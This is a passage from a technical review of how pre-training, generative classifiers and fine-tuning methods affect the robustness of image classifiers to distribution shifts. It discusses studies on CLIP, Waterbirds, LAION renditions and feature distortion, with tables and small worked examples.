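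Natural shifts are rarely purely of one type, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues split three datasets into in-support and out-of-support images. Besides ImageNetV2 and ImageNet Sketch they used ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures, cartoons and other renditions. For each dataset they trained a classifier to tell its images from ordinary ImageNet images. Its output gives an estimate of

$$\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{shift}}(x)}=\frac{p(\mathrm{ref}\mid x)}{p(\mathrm{shift}\mid x)}\cdot\frac{p(\mathrm{shift})}{p(\mathrm{ref})},$$

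which compares how common an image like $x$ is in ImageNet and in the new dataset. Images with a ratio below 0.2 counted as out-of-support.

| Dataset | In-support images | Out-of-support images | Effective robustness from pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1,920 | 8,080 | Very low on both parts |
| ImageNet Sketch | 162 | 50,727 | Much higher on the out-of-support part |
| ImageNet-R | 588 | 29,412 | Much higher on the out-of-support part |

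Out-of-support images are usually harder, so pre-training has more accuracy to regain on them. To account for this, Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave more weight to out-of-support images that were about as difficult for networks trained from scratch as the in-support images were. The benefit of pre-training shrank, but for drawings and renditions it stayed well above the benefit on in-support images.

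The split is rough. With 162 drawings, the standard error of one network's accuracy can be about four points. The ratio also measures relative frequency, not whether the image could have come from ImageNet at all. In the cats-and-dogs example, if both animals are equally common, indoor dogs make up 5% of the training photographs and 45% of the target photographs after the reversal. Their ratio is 0.11, so a perfect classifier would classify them as out-of-support, although Cohen-Wang and colleagues use this example to illustrate an in-support shift.

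Something similar may have happened with ImageNetV2. The method places 81% of its photographs out-of-support, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues say these are difficult to tell apart from the rest by eye. They suggest that networks do worse on ImageNetV2 mainly because it has more photographs that are hard to classify, which would leave little extrapolation for pre-training to improve. If that is right, as seems plausible, an out-of-support label alone doesn't predict a gain. The rule is better at identifying shifts where pre-training won't help than shifts where it will.

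### When counterexamples are scarce

Real networks change less abruptly than the theorem suggests when the first counterexamples appear. Cohen-Wang and colleagues varied the share of training images that had the tint of their class. Pre-training gave almost no effective robustness for most shares, but noticeably more when the share reached 90%. They suggest that the shift is then close to out-of-support, and that a pre-trained network learns more from the few images with a random tint than one trained from scratch.

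Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) found much larger differences in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* They fine-tuned networks on Waterbirds, where only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a water bird on land. Some networks had been pre-trained on the smaller ImageNet collection and others on the larger one.

| Network | Average accuracy, smaller collection | Worst group, smaller collection | Average accuracy, larger collection | Worst group, larger collection |
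|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, base size | 85.9% | 44.6% | 96.8% | 89.3% |
| Vision transformer, small size | 84.5% | 46.7% | 96.3% | 85.5% |
| ResNet50, standard width | 86.3% | 63.5% | 92.1% | 75.1% |
| ResNet50, triple width | 87.0% | 60.3% | 94.9% | 80.5% |

The 45-point gain on an in-support shift may not refute the rule. Average accuracy rose too, so part of the gain is probably movement along the line, and the comparison included no networks trained from scratch to show where the line lies. The transformers in the two columns also differed in the augmentation used during pre-training.

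Ghosal and colleagues attribute the gain to better generalisation from the counterexamples, and report that errors are still high when they are very scarce. Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain similar findings in language models the same way, and consider this explanation compatible with their rule. That is reasonable, but it makes the rule hard to refute. If every gain on biased data counts as extrapolation from rare examples, the rule needs a threshold for how rare they must be.

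Pre-training can affect a prediction even when the shift is in-support, partly because the subspace in the theorem contains only combinations of the actual training inputs, not of every input the training distribution could produce. If a network represents each image by thousands of features, 56 water birds on land span a small part of the possible variation, and a new one will lie partly outside it.

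Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, calculate how many examples pre-training can save. In their model, the label depends on $s$ of $d$ features, and pre-training has already found all but $m$ of them, though not their exact weights. If there is no noise and the inherited weights have the right signs, fine-tuning needs a number of examples of order

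$$s+m\log d,$$

compared with about $s\log d$ for a standard method that starts without this knowledge. With 10,000 features, of which 50 matter and 5 are still missing, these come to about 96 and 460, leaving aside constant factors. A saving like this matters most for a rare group. When pre-training has also picked up irrelevant features, however, some may survive fine-tuning, much like the sensitivity to tennis balls.

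Training time also matters, because the theorem describes only where gradient descent ends. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, use a standard approximation for very wide networks in which the error for each pattern shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$. Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $t$ is time, and $\lambda$ is larger for patterns that many training examples share, so the network learns shortcuts first. If $\lambda$ is 100 times smaller for the pattern that identifies the counterexamples than for the shortcut, the error for that pattern is still at 95% of its initial value when the error for the shortcut has fallen to 1%. If training stops there, the network's handling of counterexamples still depends mostly on its starting weights.

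The condition that the loss has a minimum also often fails, because large networks can usually fit their training data perfectly. If all four labels in the two-dimensional example were 1, the first weight would grow forever. Once it passed 1.6, the randomly started model would also give $(1,2)$ a positive score, and pre-training would no longer have an advantage on that input. This might be related to the finding in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) that the effective robustness of pre-trained networks vanishes as fine-tuning converges.

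In networks with several layers, the starting weights can also affect which features the network learns to use. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports that when several features are useful, a network tends to rely on the one that is easiest to read from its untrained layers, sometimes even when another predicts the label better. Pre-training could change which feature is easiest to read. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) prove for a simple two-layer network that pre-training can make fine-tuning favor reusing some features over others. The effect depends on the scale of the initial weights, and at some scales pre-training has no effect.

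A larger network would not necessarily solve the problem. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models that match images to text, without fine-tuning them. One test, UrbanCars, uses images of cars pasted onto city or country backgrounds with an object such as a traffic light or a cow. The number of parameters had a rank correlation of 0.68 with ImageNet accuracy but only 0.05 with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. When only model size differed, larger models scored on average 2.6 points higher on ImageNet and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars, although about half of them did better on UrbanCars. Larger and better-filtered pre-training datasets were associated with higher worst-group accuracy. These models had no biased task data to learn from, so the study tests the effect of scale more directly than it tests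 Cohen-Wang and colleagues' rule.

### Pre-training together with less biased data

If pre-training and methods for reducing bias address different failures, a developer should gain by using both. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried this on FMoW, a dataset of satellite photographs in WILDS. The training images date from 2002 to 2012 and the target images from 2016 and 2017, and networks do worse in regions with few training images. They started from a pre-trained CLIP network to address the change over time. To address the regional imbalance, they used Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which retrains only the last layer on data in which every region has equal weight.

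Each method gave some effective robustness on the worst region, and the two together gave the most. The methods corrected largely different images, and the combination corrected most of the images that either had corrected alone. DFR used validation data from outside the training distribution, so some of its gain may come from the new data rather than the balancing.

In a second application, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed the bias from the fine-tuning data. The task was to recognise blond hair in CelebA, where 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. They took photographs of women and used an image editor to make a copy of each with the opposite hair colour, discarding any changes outside the hair. Apart from some editing errors, the blond and non-blond images then differed only in hair colour. To use this method, a developer must know what should determine the label but doesn't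 need to list every feature that should be irrelevant.

CLIP fine-tuned on all of CelebA had hardly more effective robustness than networks trained from scratch. CLIP fine-tuned on just 64 images from the new collection, 32 originals and 32 edited copies, had high accuracy and high effective robustness. Networks trained from scratch on the new images were also robust, but needed many more images to reach a similar accuracy. The pre-trained network did better on men than expected from its accuracy on women, although the fine-tuning images included no men.

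The result depended on more than the 64 training images. CLIP started as a classifier built from the words "blond" and "non-blond", so it could already do the task to some extent. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also chose the learning rate by averaging over 32 small datasets drawn from a pool of 16,000 images, which a developer with only 64 images could not do. A simpler dataset of 64 images of women, half of them blond, also worked, though less well than the edited images. It seems fair to conclude that a small unbiased dataset can be more useful than a large biased one when pre-training provides the other abilities the task requires.

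### Generative classifiers

Changing the training objective can also reduce reliance on shortcuts, without unbiased data or pre-training. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of a label given an input. A generative classifier learns how probable the input is for each label and then applies Bayes' rule,

$$\hat y=\arg\max_y\;p(x\mid y)\,p(y).$$

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built generative classifiers from diffusion models for images and a language model for text. The image classifier adds noise to an image, predicts that noise under each possible label, and chooses the label with the smallest average error. They trained all classifiers from scratch and chose their settings by ID validation.

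The table compares ordinary training with the generative classifiers. The target score is accuracy at the new hospital for Camelyon17, in the region with the lowest accuracy in later years for FMoW, and in the group with the lowest accuracy for the other datasets. In CivilComments, the classifier must label online comments as toxic or not.

| Dataset | Ordinary, ID | Ordinary, target | Generative, ID | Generative, target |
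|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 50.5% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 27.5% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 53.3% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative classifiers moved up the same line as the ordinary ones. They rose above it on CelebA and CivilComments, and perhaps on Camelyon17, where the results were noisy. The gain on CelebA is less remarkable given that an ordinary classifier trained on equal numbers of blond and non-blond people reached 68.9%. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose, but ID accuracy fell by almost 11 points.

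Li, Kumar and Pathak think the generative classifier's advantage comes from examples where the shortcut works. Once an ordinary classifier labels these correctly and with confidence, their gradient almost disappears and the network learns little more from them. A generative classifier still has to model the rest of the input. On CivilComments, the gradient from these examples vanished in the ordinary classifier and persisted in the generative one. Adding a general text-prediction objective to the ordinary classifier did not help. Its worst-group accuracy was 35.4% with the objective and 35.7% without it. Learning to model text was evidently not enough unless the model did so separately for each label.

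Generative classifiers can also do worse than discriminative ones. Li, Kumar and Pathak show this with an artificial task whose inputs contain a reliable feature equal to the label plus normal noise, a shortcut that agrees with the label 90% of the time, and many irrelevant features. They compare logistic regression with linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative classifier that models every feature as a bell curve. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.15, the generative method gave the shortcut almost no weight after only 16 examples, whereas logistic regression needed thousands. When the standard deviation was 0.6, the generative method did worse than logistic regression both in and out of distribution.

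The reversal does not depend on the size of the training set. With unlimited data, noise of 0.6 and a shortcut that takes the values 1 and −1, discriminant analysis gives the reliable feature a weight of 5.6 and the shortcut 4.4. Logistic regression gives them 5.6 and 2.2. When the shortcut misleads, discriminant analysis is right 63% of the time and logistic regression 84%. Discriminant analysis relies too much on the shortcut because it assumes a bell curve, which describes a feature with only two values badly.

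Li, Kumar and Pathak also fine-tuned a ResNet50 pre-trained on ImageNet to recognise blond hair in CelebA. Pre-training improved the network, but most of the gap in effective robustness between it and the generative classifier remained. This result fits Cohen-Wang and colleagues' rule, although it is a single comparison on one dataset.

The generative image classifiers also relied partly on pre-training, because the network that compressed their input images had learned from other data. Replacing that network with a simple method fitted only to the task images raised accuracy at the new hospital from 90.8% to 93.8%, but lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 79.4% to 61.7%, which is still nearly twice the score of ordinary training. The larger obstacle for now is computation, since classifying one tumour patch takes 200 passes through the diffusion model, 100 for each label.

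## CLIP: where the robustness of large-scale pre-training comes from

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million images paired with captions instead of class labels. It can classify photographs without fine-tuning, and when used this way, it lost much less accuracy on the ImageNet variants than earlier networks did. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) report in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that most ImageNet networks score about 12 percentage points lower on the replica ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet itself, while CLIP scores only 6 points lower. Years of work on training algorithms had not achieved this improvement. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found almost no effective robustness on ImageNetV2, probably because they had fine-tuned their networks on ImageNet first.

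CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a vector $v$ and one that turns a text into a vector $t$ of the same length. Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, set out how they learn. For a batch of $B$ images with their captions, half of the training loss is

$$-\sum_{b=1}^{B}\ln\frac{\exp\big(\cos(v_b,t_b)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{b'=1}^{B}\exp\big(\cos(v_b,t_{b'})/\tau\big)},$$

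where $\cos$ measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction and $\tau$ is a learned number. This half rewards the networks for finding the right caption for each image, and the other half for finding the right image for each caption. For example, let $\tau$ be 0.1 and let an image have a cosine of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.1 with two others. The fraction is then 0.79, as if CLIP were 79% sure of the right caption. To classify a photograph, a developer writes a caption such as "a photo of a lion" for every class and picks the class whose caption has the highest cosine with the image.

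Networks trained on ImageNet have an advantage on the ImageNet test set that CLIP lacks, which makes their drop on other test sets look larger. Crabbé and colleagues cite *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, which found that no model, including CLIP, was significantly more robust than the rest when photographs from another collection also served as ID data. CLIP is more robust to shifts away from ImageNet, but this may not be a general property of the network.

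### Ruling out size, captions and the loss

Fang and colleagues considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, the distribution it came from, the use of language in training, the use of language in classification, and the loss function. They could rule out size because, as Miller and colleagues had found, a smaller training set only moves a network along the line.

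To test the role of language in training, Fang and colleagues needed images with both captions and class labels. Much of ImageNet came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of its training images. They then trained one network on the captions, as in CLIP, and another on the class labels of the same images. Both had roughly the same effective robustness, well below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness. With full captions, the caption-trained network scored 31.5% on ImageNet and only 2.7% on sketches, so training with language was not enough for it to recognise drawings.

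In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues removed language almost entirely from training. CLIP is robust when trained on YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images. The researchers first trained a network on these images alone, by having it match altered copies of the same picture. They then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. The network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on the same collection. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's.

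The last two candidates, caption wording and the training loss, also failed to explain CLIP's robustness. Of more than a hundred ways of wording the class captions, some increased effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Mixing in random guesses has the same effect, since guessing is equally inaccurate on every test set. Several networks trained on ImageNet with losses similar to CLIP's had little or no effective robustness.

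The remaining explanation is the training distribution. The argument for it is convincing, but Fang and colleagues did not determine which of the distribution's many properties matters. Varied images may teach a network better features in general, or web data may simply include the kinds of image found in the supposedly unseen test sets.

### Had CLIP seen drawings before?

OpenAI never released CLIP's training images, so researchers study where its robustness comes from using LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that LAION-400M contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet Sketch, while ImageNet's own training set contains near-duplicates of only 0.04%. CLIP recognised about 35% of the sketches that had no close match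 in LAION-400M and up to 69% of those with a duplicate.

To find out how much this overlap matters, they removed it and trained CLIP again. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION image that was even more similar to the sketch. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images and left a dataset no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is.

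Accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained on ImageNet with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 14%, so CLIP's lead over such a network shrank from about 36 points to 31. Removing the training images too similar to any of six test sets lowered accuracy on the sketches to 44.1%, so close matches explained only a small part of CLIP's robustness.

However, the pruned collection still contained many drawings. If the test set had a sketch of a dog, the pruning removed similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of cats. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues later tried to remove the whole domain (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as photographs, renditions (such as drawings and paintings) or ambiguous, and used most of these to train classifiers to sort other LAION images. With strict settings, the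 classifiers identified 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions.

They then trained CLIP from scratch on three sets of 57 million images. The table gives average accuracy on five test sets of photographs and seven of renditions, before and after the classifiers removed images of the wrong kind from them.

| Training images | Photographs | Renditions | Photographs, cleaned | Renditions, cleaned |
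|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of LAION | 37.6% | 40.7% | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs only | 36.9% | 22.0% | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% | 39.0% | 40.8% |

When trained without renditions, CLIP lost about half its accuracy on them and almost none on photographs. Putting renditions back restored the accuracy (third row), so the strict sorting probably did not damage the training set in some other way. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs alone would probably not recover the lost accuracy.

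The two studies are compatible because renditions remained in the LAION training data after the pruning for all six test sets. They made up at least 7.9% of the images before pruning and at least 6.4% afterwards. CLIP needed drawings in its training data, but not near-copies of the test drawings. Apparently it can combine what it learned about dogs from photographs with what it learned about drawing styles from pictures of other things. Consistent with this, the later study found that the more photographs the training set contained, the fewer renditions CLIP needed to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

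This also changes how to read the extrapolation rule of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, because drawings are out-of-support for ImageNet but not for CLIP's training data.

The overlap with renditions cannot explain all of CLIP's robustness. On ImageNetV2 and two other sets of photographs, one with unusual viewpoints and backgrounds and one chosen to be difficult, CLIP trained only on photographs was as robust as CLIP trained on all of LAION. However, the web may well contain many photographs with unusual viewpoints, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not try to remove these from the training data.

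### Which pre-training data help

If robustness depends on what the data contain, different collections should help with different shifts. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP separately on six sources, including Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-photo site Shutterstock. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, and Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, which shows household objects from unusual angles. On ImageNetV2, models trained on all six sources fell on the same line.

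Mixing 7.5 million Flickr images with 7.5 million LAION images gave a line between those of the two sources rather than combining their strengths. Changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one to the other. Using all 30 million images gave the same line as the equal mixture of 15 million. Averaging the outputs of two networks, one trained on each source, also gave a line between the two.

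This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that pre-training helps by widening the convex hull of the training data. The hull of Flickr and LAION images contains both sources, so by that account the mixture should be at least as robust as the better source alone. Robustness evidently depends on the proportions of the sources as well as on their coverage.

For fine-tuned networks, the amount of pre-training data seems to matter more than its content. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023), Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues pre-trained networks on different parts of ImageNet and of iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. They then fine-tuned all the networks on 129,000 wildlife photographs from iWildCam and compared their effective robustness to new cameras.

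Pre-training on 5,000 images did no better than training from scratch, but 25,000 images helped noticeably, and more helped further. With the total held at 60,000 images, the number of classes they came from made no difference. Reducing the number of subclasses within each class to a third had no effect either. Merging ImageNet's 1,000 labels into five broad ones lowered robustness, but left it well above that of networks trained from scratch.

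Most surprisingly, pre-training on ImageNet's 600 object classes gave roughly the same effective robustness as pre-training on its 400 animal classes, with about 600,000 images in each group, although the task was to recognise animals. Animals in the object images are unlikely to explain this, because only about 1% of the ImageNet images that experts had checked showed both an animal and a labelled object. Pre-training on computer-generated fractals also helped, but much less than pre-training on natural images, even with ten times as many fractals.

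Pre-training must have supplied features here that are useful for images in general. Test-set overlap can hardly be the reason, since neither teapots nor fractals resemble an impala at a new waterhole. CLIP's robustness to drawings, however, seems to come from having drawings in its training set.

Quantity can matter here even though Fang and colleagues ruled out size, because they studied networks that get all their training from one distribution. In the wildlife experiments, the fine-tuning data stayed the same and the pre-training data determined the starting weights. A network pre-trained on only 5,000 images starts fine-tuning from weights that are probably little better than random. The wildlife result comes from a single task and might not hold for a shift that only some pre-training datasets cover.

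### A hundred pre-trained models

A developer usually cannot assemble a pre-training set, but can choose among published networks. In *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection*, Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 100 of these networks, using more than 120,000 GPU hours. Their main comparison included only networks pre-trained on versions of ImageNet, because LAION contains images that resemble the sketches in DomainNet.

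The table compares three options on unseen domains: a ResNet50 with ordinary training, the same network with the best specialised algorithm from DomainBed, and the best pre-trained network with ordinary training. (Naganuma and colleagues tested on selected domains, so the scores differ from DomainBed's averages over all domains.)

| Dataset | ResNet50, ERM | ResNet50, best algorithm | Best pre-trained network, ERM |
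|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 88.1% | 89.1% | 96.7% |
| Office-Home | 62.7% | 64.7% | 87.4% |
| DomainNet | 58.4% | 59.5% | 77.8% |
| VLCS | 76.4% | 77.5% | 82.2% |

The best algorithm added at most 2 points to ordinary training. A better network then added up to 22.7 points more.

The comparison somewhat favours the choice of network. On three of the four datasets, the best network was a large vision transformer with over ten times as many parameters as a ResNet50, pre-trained on 14 million images. The gain therefore combines the effects of architecture, size and data, and it requires more computation. Larger pre-training sets still helped when the architecture stayed the same, at least on PACS.

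Much of the gain is probably movement along the line relating ID and OOD accuracy. Among networks with high validation accuracy, the two were closely correlated, and choosing by ID validation gave nearly the best result. If the pre-trained network counts as a setting, it is by far the most valuable one in the search, and a developer can choose it without target data. However, Naganuma and colleagues warn against networks whose training recipes are tailored to the standard ImageNet benchmark, because these transferred less well.

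### Does pre-training widen what a network represents?

People often explain such results by saying that pre-training gives a network broader or richer representations. Crabbé and colleagues tested one version of this claim on 39 models. They used images labelled with 1,197 concepts, such as "street", "pink" or "metal", and checked which concepts each network's last layer encoded. A direction in that layer counted as encoding a concept if it separated images that had the concept from images that didn't, with an average precision of at least 0.9.

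CLIP encoded more concepts than networks trained on ImageNet labels, but so did some of the networks that Fang and colleagues trained on ImageNet with captions, which are not robust. The number of concepts seems to reflect the use of language in training, and does not indicate robustness. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, likewise found that descriptive captions preserve more variation in CLIP's features. However, they studied robustness to classes that are rare in training, not to a new domain.

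Another measurement did separate robust networks from the rest. In many robust CLIP models, a few features in the last layer had far larger values than the others. Crabbé and colleagues detected this with the kurtosis, the average fourth power of the features after rescaling them to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 3 for values that follow a bell curve, and would be about 510 if only one of 512 features were active. The networks that weren't robust never had a kurtosis much above 3, and fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered both kurtosis and robustness. If anything, a few dominant features suggest that a network relies on a narrow set of features rather than a broad one. Crabbé and colleagues suspect that large, varied datasets cause both the outlier features and the robustness, in which case the outliers would accompany robustness without causing it.

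CLIP's features also preserve the differences between domains. The nearest neighbours of a sketch share its style as well as its subject, which is why Mayilvahanan and colleagues could use distances between features to find similar training images. So CLIP evidently doesn't recognise drawings by discarding the difference between a drawing and a photograph, which is what algorithms such as DANN try to make a network do. Subject and style may occupy separate directions, which would let a classifier use subject and ignore style, but none of these experiments tested this.

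Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, trained a new network to reproduce the features that a robust network such as CLIP gives for ID images, then trained a last layer on top of each network. The copy did about as well as the original on ID data. On the ImageNet variants, it closed only about half of the gap in effective robustness between ordinary networks and the original, and on iWildCam and DomainNet it did worse. A network can therefore match CLIP's features for ordinary photographs and still respond differently to a drawing, so those features don't fully capture what makes CLIP robust.

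Their explanation is that networks learn background features along with useful ones, even when the background is uncorrelated with the label. They prove this for a simple two-layer network. They reject the simpler explanation, that the original had seen OOD images and the copy had not, because CLIP had stayed robust when similar images were pruned from its training data. The later experiment with photographs and renditions weakens that argument considerably. The copy may have failed, at least on drawings, simply because it had never seen one.

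Research on model weights has not settled the matter. Bae, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure*, report weight statistics that rank models by robustness within groups of 5 to 16. But they chose each group's statistic using the outcomes it was meant to predict, and the number of parameters did at least as well in six of the 15 groups. Their theory links more spread-out features to larger drops in accuracy, which is the opposite of the widening claim. However, two of their repairs reduced the drop while the features became more spread out, which contradicts the theory.

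### Foundation models for tables

Pre-training has recently also become common for tables, such as medical or financial records. A tabular foundation model is pre-trained on many tables, some real and some artificial. It then takes the labelled rows of a new task as input and predicts the labels of further rows without any change to its weights. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine such models on three tasks: predicting whether people repay a loan, whether a child has too much lead in the blood, and whether someone votes. The target data differed from the training rows in the share of people who repay, in household poverty and in region, respectively.

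Models with every kind of pre-training performed worse under shift, with AUROC drops ranging from 0.003 to 0.060 and largest for blood lead. The TabPFN models, which Loza and colleagues class as pre-trained on real tables, generally scored highest on both ID and OOD data. But models pre-trained on real tables had a larger average gap (0.019) than those pre-trained on artificial ones (0.012). ID and OOD scores rose together across models, much as they do for image classifiers that follow the linear trend.

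These averages are too rough to show that artificial tables are safer. Two of the nine models have no results for voting, and the paper describes one of them, TabFM, as pre-trained on real tables in one place and on artificial ones in another. Every model in the study was also pre-trained, so the study cannot show whether pre-training itself narrows the gap.

Still, the contrast with CLIP makes sense. LAION contained millions of drawings, so CLIP had already learned about the domain missing from ImageNet, whereas millions of artificial tables contain nothing about how lead exposure differs between poor and rich households.

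## Fine-tuning: how a pre-trained model can lose robustness

CLIP can recognise drawings because its training data contained many of them, but fine-tuning it on photographs may weaken this ability. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only the last layer, on ten distribution shifts. Fine-tuning had higher average accuracy on in-distribution data (85.1% against 82.9%), but linear probing did better on out-of-distribution data (66.2% against 59.3%).

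They also tried the two in sequence, first training the last layer alone and then fine-tuning the whole network from there. This method, LP-FT, averaged 85.7% accuracy on ID data and 68.9% on OOD data. The table gives OOD accuracy for six of the ten shifts.

| Training images | Test images | Fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Replica of CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
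| CIFAR-10 | Same classes, another collection (STL) | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| Some kinds of each animal (Living-17) | Other kinds, such as polar bears instead of black bears | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| Some kinds of each object or animal (Entity-30) | Other kinds | 60.7% | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| Satellite photographs of North America | Africa and Europe | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
| Sketches (DomainNet) | Photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |

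The other four shifts are from ImageNet to its variants. Most of the average gap comes from DomainNet and two of these variants, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A (photographs that a ResNet50 gets wrong), where probing led by 18 to 24 points. All three experiments started from CLIP. On DomainNet, fine-tuning was also five points worse on new sketches, perhaps because there were only about 20,000 training images. This lower ID accuracy would predict some of the OOD loss, so the DomainNet result makes fine-tuning look less robust than it is.

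Kumar and colleagues chose all settings by ID validation. A developer who used the same score to choose between fine-tuning and probing would pick fine-tuning for five of the six training sets, although probing did better on seven of the nine shifts from those five sets. Adding LP-FT to the options mostly solves this problem. It matched or beat both alternatives on ID data for every training set except the satellite photographs, so the developer would usually select it.

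Choosing better hyperparameters for ordinary fine-tuning helped much less. When Kumar and colleagues used OOD data to choose the learning rate and when to stop training, fine-tuning rose to 61.3%, still well below the 67.1% that probing reached when tuned the same way.

### How fine-tuning distorts features

A network with only three weights illustrates their explanation. Given an input $(x_1,x_2)$, the network outputs $v(b_1x_1+b_2x_2)$, where $b=(b_1,b_2)$ are the features and $v$ is the last-layer weight. Suppose the right answer is always $0.6x_1+0.8x_2$ and pre-training has found the perfect features $(0.6,0.8)$. The last layer is new and starts at $v=0$. The only fine-tuning example is the input $(1,0)$ with the answer 0.6.

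Linear probing leaves the features alone and raises $v$ to 1. The network then predicts 0.8 for the unfamiliar input $(0,1)$, which is correct.

Full fine-tuning changes all three weights at once. With very small steps and a remaining error of $r=0.6-vb_1$, the weights change at the rates

$$\frac{dv}{dt}=2rb_1,\qquad \frac{db_1}{dt}=2rv,\qquad \frac{db_2}{dt}=0.$$

The second feature doesn't change because $x_2$ is zero in training. The first two equations imply that $b_1^2-v^2$ keeps its starting value of 0.36. Training ends when $vb_1=0.6$, which gives $v^4+0.36v^2=0.36$, so $v\approx0.67$ and $b_1\approx0.90$.

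| Method | Last-layer weight | Features | Prediction at (1, 0) | Prediction at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.67 | (0.90, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.53 |
| LP-FT | 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Fine-tuning fits the training example partly by enlarging the first feature. The final last-layer weight, $v = 0.67$, suits the enlarged feature but is too small for the unchanged second feature. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. Stopping early would not help, because $v$ rises steadily from 0 to this value and the prediction at $(0,1)$ never exceeds 0.53. After probing, the error is already zero, so all the gradients are zero and fine-tuning changes nothing.

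In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' one-layer model, weights for directions missing from the training data also stayed fixed, so the model kept what it had learned about those directions in pre-training. With a second layer on top, the last layer can give these preserved features the wrong weights.

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for two-layer linear networks. As the pre-trained features approach perfection, the OOD error of probing becomes negligible compared with that of fine-tuning throughout training. The proof assumes that OOD inputs vary in directions the training data do not span. If the features are imperfect, fine-tuning has lower ID error than probing because it can correct them. Their guarantee for LP-FT covers only the case where the features are perfect and the fine-tuning stage changes nothing, so the theory does not explain why LP-FT often beat probing in the experiments.

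Real networks fit the theory only loosely. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of OOD images almost as far as those of ID images (an average distance of 0.0167, against 0.0188). On the satellite photographs, the OOD features moved farther than the ID features. LP-FT provides better evidence for the theory. It starts with a trained last layer, and it moved the ID features on Living-17 by only 0.0011.

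### When fine-tuning is the better choice

The quality of the frozen features limits how well probing can do. When Kumar and colleagues started from an older network with weaker features, fine-tuning scored 71% on the unfamiliar animals in Living-17 and probing scored 66%. Fine-tuning also did better on the replicas of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where the shift is small and adapting the features to the task matters more.

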